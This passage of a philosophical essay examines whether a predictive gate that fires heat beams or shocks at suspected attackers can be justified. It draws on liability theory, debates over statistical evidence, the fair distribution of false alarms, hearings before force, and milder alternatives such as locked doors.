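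They leave out the moral difference between causing harm and failing to prevent it. *Self-Defense and the Problem of the Innocent Attacker* (1994) describes a strong presumption against causing harm, even when moving a harm from one person to another would reduce the total. The formula can allow for this by giving extra weight to H, but the mathematics doesn't determine how much. If harm done to a harmless person counts ten times as much, the 1% threshold rises to about 9%.

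Criminal courts treat convicting an innocent person as worse than acquitting a guilty one. Thomson (1986), in *Liability and Individualized Evidence*, cites a survey in which over two-thirds of judges put "beyond a reasonable doubt" at a probability of 95% or less. By the same formula, a 95% threshold means that a wrongful conviction is 19 times as bad as a wrongful acquittal. By contrast, a gate with a 1% threshold treats missing an attacker as 99 times as bad as hitting a harmless person. The two thresholds need not match, because prison is far worse than a burst of heat and an acquittal seldom leads to an immediate killing. Still, an operator who chooses 1% should have to defend that 99-to-1 ratio openly.

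### Whether the person has lost the right not to be harmed

*The Basis of Moral Liability to Defensive Killing* (McMahan, 2005) separates two justifications for harming someone. The harm may wrong him but prevent something much worse, or he may be liable to it, meaning that because of how he has acted, the harm neither wrongs him nor violates his rights. McMahan writes about killing but thinks that much of the argument extends to lesser harms. The threshold formula offers only the first justification, whereas ordinary self-defence usually relies on liability. Liability explains why a woman may injure two attackers to save herself, even if that causes more total harm than submitting would have.

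A harmless man at the gate is not liable. On McMahan's account, a person is liable if he is morally responsible for a threat of unjust harm. A careful driver whose car goes out of control through bad luck is liable, because he chose to do something he knew could endanger others. A man about to press "send" on a phone that a villain has secretly connected to a bomb is not liable, because phoning people is not risky. Hurrying towards a gate is much more like phoning someone than driving, and the harmless man poses no threat. Each false positive therefore wrongs somebody, however careful the operator was.

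A harmless man targeted by mistake may also have a right to fight back. In a case McMahan discusses, a murderer's harmless twin has car trouble and knocks at a house to ask for help. The frightened resident mistakes him for the murderer and lunges at him with a knife. Most people think the twin may defend himself, even though the resident's mistake was reasonable. If so, a harmless man whom the gate is burning may presumably smash the device. The software could then record his self-defense as an attack, even though its own error provoked it.

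Liability is harder to settle for people who intend harm but have not started. McMahan asks whether someone who intends to kill an innocent person in the future is already liable, and whether actively preparing to do so matters. McMahan leaves both questions open and says he does not know where to draw the line once liability no longer depends on an actual threat.

Ferzan (2012) argues in *Culpable Aggression* that an aggressor becomes liable once he intends to kill without justification or excuse, if the defender must use force to survive. In *Beyond Crime and Commitment*, Ferzan (2011) argues that the state may restrict a dangerous person's liberty once he has begun a course of criminal conduct. By either test, a man who has set out for the gate to kill the guard could be liable before he draws his knife. If the software instead predicts that a man will lose his temper when the guard turns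 him away, he could not be liable, because he has not yet formed any intention.

Someone who has formed an intention may still abandon it. Schwerzmann (2021), in *Abolish! Against the Use of Risk Assessment Algorithms at Sentencing*, objects that predictive sentencing treats a person's present as doomed by the past. Supporters of prediction can reply that a good forecast already accounts for changes of mind. If 100 men approach meaning to attack and 40 will turn back, the software should report a 60% probability of attack for each man. That forecast is accurate, but it does not justify hurting the 40. Force against them was unnecessary, so it fails Ferzan's condition that the defender has no other way to survive. A spoken warning would let them turn back unhurt.

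Ferzan also considers people liable if they knowingly behave in a way that may look like such an attack, without justification or excuse. This includes someone who points a realistic toy gun at the guard as a joke. An operator might try to extend this liability to runners by putting up a sign warning that the gate will spray anyone who runs. People would then know that the machine treats running as a sign of attack, but a woman chasing her small child towards the road would still have a good reason to run.

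### Whether statistics can justify harming one person

Thomson imagines that a weaving taxi forces a Mrs Smith off the road at night. She cannot see its colour, but Red Cab runs six of every ten taxis in town. The probability that Red Cab was responsible is 60%, which seems to satisfy the civil standard of "more probable than not". Yet most people are uneasy about making the company pay. Thomson suggests this is because the evidence has no causal connection to the fact to be proved, so a correct verdict would be "just luck". If a witness had seen a red taxi, there would be such a connection, because the taxi's redness would explain what he saw.

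A risk score resembles the share of red taxis, because nothing the man is about to do has caused it. Thomson accepts evidence that shares a cause with the fact in question, as when a driver's drunkenness explains two crashes a few blocks apart. If an intention to attack makes a man circle the compound, and will later make him strike, then the circling is evidence about him in particular. The objection is therefore much stronger against a gate that relies on files than against one that assesses behaviour well.

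*Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge* (Enoch, Spectre and Fisher, 2012) explains the unease through a property called sensitivity. A belief is sensitive if the believer would most probably not have held it if it were false. A belief based on the man's score fails this test, because his file would be the same if he had come to deliver a parcel. A belief based on the illustrative detector's alarm seems to pass, because the detector raises no alarm for 99% of harmless people. But more than 99% of its alarms are still false, so sensitivity cannot be enough to justify force.

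Enoch and colleagues would rather their children live under a legal system that convicts fewer innocent people than under one that convicts only on evidence good enough for knowledge. Their practical objection to convicting on statistics alone is that it weakens the incentive to obey the law. If 98% of a stadium crowd got in without paying, and courts convict on that figure alone, a man outside gains no protection from conviction by buying a ticket. Similarly, if a gate shocks everyone with a high score, peaceful intentions do not protect a person who scores high.

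In *Algorithmic Decision-making, Statistical Evidence and the Rule of Law*, Chiao (2023) answers that people also obey the law for moral and social reasons, so the damage to incentives will often be small. That is probably true at the gate, where few visitors would turn violent just because good behaviour did not protect them. But the peaceful man with a high score can still avoid the shock only by staying away.

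Chiao also points out that some legal questions are about probability. A judge deciding on bail must judge whether the accused is at elevated risk of fleeing or committing a crime, and cannot wait to see what happens. Refusing to use statistics can also be unjust. Ross (2021), in *Justice in epistemic gaps*, defends using them to compensate people harmed by a drug or an industrial process when nobody can show which of several firms was responsible. *Causation, Statistical Evidence, and Toxic Torts* notes that courts already accept such evidence in cases of toxic exposure. These are good reasons to reject an absolute ban on statistics, although a shock, unlike a mistaken payment, cannot be reversed.

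Enoch and Spectre, in *Statistical Resentment*, agree that doctors should diagnose from statistics if they have nothing better, but think it is wrong to resent a colleague for gossiping when the only evidence is that nearly everyone in the office gossips. They are also suspicious of resenting people for things they have not yet done, even when the evidence is specific to them. Using force to protect people need not involve blaming anyone, which makes it look more like the doctor's diagnosis than like resentment. But a doctor runs risks with a patient for that patient's own good, while protective force hurts one person to protect others.

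An example from Chiao shows how far the objection reaches. In a prison yard, 99 of 100 prisoners join an attack on a guard, and no evidence shows which one held back. Sceptics about statistical evidence think a court should not convict any of them on that figure alone. But if the attack were about to begin and tear gas were the only way to save the guard, it would be hard to tell his colleagues not to use it. The innocent prisoner would deserve an apology and compensation, but 99% seems good enough for defence, even if not for punishment, whereas the figure at the illustrative gate is 0.9%.

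### Who suffers the mistakes

The threshold formula uses only the total harm, regardless of who suffers it. Suppose 200 commuters each make 500 of the 100,000 passages through the gate. If the roughly 1,000 false alarms fall evenly, each commuter is hit five times. If they all fall on ten people whose tremor or limp triggers them, each of those ten is hit 100 times. The total is the same, but the ten have a much stronger complaint because they alone are harmed for everyone else's safety.

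Whether a system uses force on someone can depend as much on where they live as on how they walk. Chiao gives the example of a test that catches 90% of people with a trait and wrongly flags 20% of those without it. In a district where 10% of people have the trait, a third of those flagged have it. Where 30% have the trait, about two-thirds of those flagged do. A gate with a threshold of 50% would therefore fire on flagged people in the second district but not in the first. Two harmless men could behave identically, and only the one from the more violent district would be hurt.

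Jorgensen, in *Algorithms and the Individual in Criminal Law*, argues that people have a right to a fair share of the burdens of law enforcement. They must be able to anticipate which facts about them will count, and choose to avoid them. Risk tools often fail this test by counting facts people can't choose, such as how their parents treated them. Dancy (2026), in *Beyond Algorithmic Equality*, reports that financial stress, parental neglect, domestic violence and the criminality of relatives can all raise a person's reoffending score.

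Operators can reply that human guards also repeatedly pick on the same people, and that software is easier to audit and correct. They could exempt known commuters, or switch off the weapon for anyone it has already hit by mistake. These remedies would help, but Jorgensen's condition creates a further problem for any detector of intent. Harmless people can avoid the signs that trigger the detector only if the operator publishes them, and then attackers can avoid them too. A rule against raising a weapon at the guard does not have this problem, because an attacker who obeys it is no longer attacking in that way.

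Compensation would put some of the burden back on the operator. McMahan thinks it would be more just for a careful driver to pay for injuries he causes through bad luck, since he chose a risky activity. Someone who installs a gate knowing that most of the people it targets will be harmless has chosen a much greater risk. Paying everyone hit by mistake would also show the operator the cost of the threshold he set.

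### Pain without a hearing

A person in court can answer the case against him. Chiao values this opportunity separately from accuracy, so even a machine that never made a mistake could wrong someone by hurting him before he could speak. Having reviewers approve each shot does not solve this problem unless they can talk to the person targeted.

Early notice is the main advantage claimed for prediction, but it is also a reason to let the person speak before force is used, because it leaves time for a question. One objection is that self-defence never includes a hearing, since a guard does not question a man who is swinging a bat at him. This is a good objection when there are two seconds left, but not when the prediction comes early enough to ask.

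### Three cases

A man 20 metres away sprints at a guard with a raised knife. At 6 metres per second he will reach the guard in a little over three seconds, which leaves no time for a hearing. If he means to stab the guard, he is liable to defensive force on almost any account, and his raised arm is evidence about him, not about people like him. He may be severely ill, in which case he might be what Bazargan (2016), in *Defensive Liability Without Culpability*, calls a "minimally responsible threatener", someone who bears some responsibility for a wrongful threat but is not culpable. That would be a reason to use pepper spray instead of a bullet, but the guard would not have to let himself be stabbed. There is also a small chance that the man is fleeing from someone else and holds the knife to protect himself. The objections do not defeat the case for force, though a machine that fired here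 would be responding mainly to an act.

The case of a man who ignores a warning depends heavily on the setting. On an ordinary street he may have an innocent reason to keep going, and he is not liable under Ferzan's rule unless he knew how his silence would look and had no excuse. The probability of an attack is also likely far below any reasonable threshold. On a closed road, after several barriers and repeated warnings in different languages, few harmless people would keep coming, and the probability of an attack could be well above the 10% threshold. The statistical objection would then be much weaker, and the decision would depend on whether something milder could stop him.

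The man with a high risk score has the strongest complaint. He may have formed no intention, he cannot change his file by behaving well, and the file may reflect things that other people did to him. The threshold formula does not justify force against him either. Even on generous assumptions, a person at the top of Chicago's list had about a 1 in 33 million chance of shooting someone in a given five seconds. A shock on that basis would be justified only if stopping the attack did about 33 million times as much good as a wrongful shock does harm.

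Supporters could propose using the score only to settle doubtful cases. But if two men behave in exactly the same way, their files would then determine which of them the gate fires at. Enoch and Spectre think that using statistics about a person's group is a problem even to break a tie, for example when choosing a partner for a mathematics assignment. Using the score to break a tie over who receives an electric shock needs a much stronger justification than that.

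### Locks, alarms and guards

The same prediction can set off responses that hurt nobody.

| Response | Effect on a harmless person | Effect on an attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Lock a door | A short wait | Keeps him out, unless he can break in or is already inside |
| Sound an alarm | A fright | Lets people take cover, but may make him hurry |
| Call a guard | A few questions | The guard can talk to him or restrain him, but needs time to arrive |
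| Fire a heat beam or pepper spray | Pain and a small risk of lasting injury | May turn him back |

Weak evidence can justify locking a door. Suppose that stopping an attack is worth 99 times H, that the door stops 90% of attackers, and that a wait outside is one-hundredth as bad as being shot by the gate. Locking the door is then justified whenever the probability of an attack is above about 1 in 8,900. When the illustrative detector raises an alarm, that probability is 0.9%, more than 80 times the threshold, so an alarm would be a good reason to lock the door.

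Once the door is locked, firing the weapon can add at most the remaining 10% of the benefit, or 9.9 times H, so the threshold for firing rises from 1% to about 9%. If the door stopped every attacker, firing would add no benefit, and no probability of attack could justify it. An alarm or a guard also raises the threshold if it prevents some of the attacks that the weapon would have prevented.

Whether a less harmful alternative exists affects a person's liability to force as well as the weighing of harms. According to *Duty and Liability* (2012), McMahan requires that killing someone in defence be necessary to avert the threat. Steinhoff (2015), in *Self-Defense and the Necessity Condition*, argues that innocent aggressors lose only their right against necessary force, while culpable ones also lose some protection against unnecessary force. Even on Steinhoff's view, then, if a locked door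 would stop a confused man, using the heat beam on him would violate his rights, though perhaps not those of a would-be murderer. A machine that cannot tell the two apart should give both the protection owed to the confused man.

Guards may also have to accept some risk. Ford argues that a defender should share the harm or risk equally with a threatening person who is not to blame, if that lets both survive, and that this duty weakens as the person becomes more culpable. McMahan similarly suggests that a pedestrian might have to accept a minor injury if the alternative was to kill the careful driver. Most people whom the gate flags are not threats at all, so they have an even stronger claim to have the guard share the risk. A guard could reasonably be required to stand behind a screen and wait a few seconds longer, even if that made his job slightly more dangerous.

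An operator cannot justify force as necessary if it is necessary only because the operator didn't install a lock. If a company buys a heat beam but doesn't fit a lockable door, the beam may be the only way to stop an attacker at the critical moment. But that is a result of the company's decision, and a harmless visitor mistaken for an attacker should not have to suffer for it.

Sometimes every alternative to force is too slow. If a door takes four seconds to close, a man running at 6 metres per second can get through it from anywhere within 24 metres. A guard who needs 30 seconds to arrive will be too late unless the man starts at least 180 metres away. But someone charging the entrance with a weapon at that distance has usually started to do something a camera can see.

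The hardest case is a man in a crowded hall who has a hidden bomb and shows nothing until he sets it off. Locking the doors would trap people with him, an alarm might make him act at once, and a guard might die trying to reach him. So many lives are at stake that the formula could permit force at a very low probability. Yet pain might not stop him from pressing a switch, and an electric shock might contract his muscles and make him press it. If the weapon is as likely to cause the explosion as to prevent it, B is zero or negative, and even a certain prediction would not justify using it. Less-lethal force has a better chance against a man within arm's reach of the guard who is starting to draw a knife. No lock or call for help would work in the half second left, but by then he has already begun the attack.
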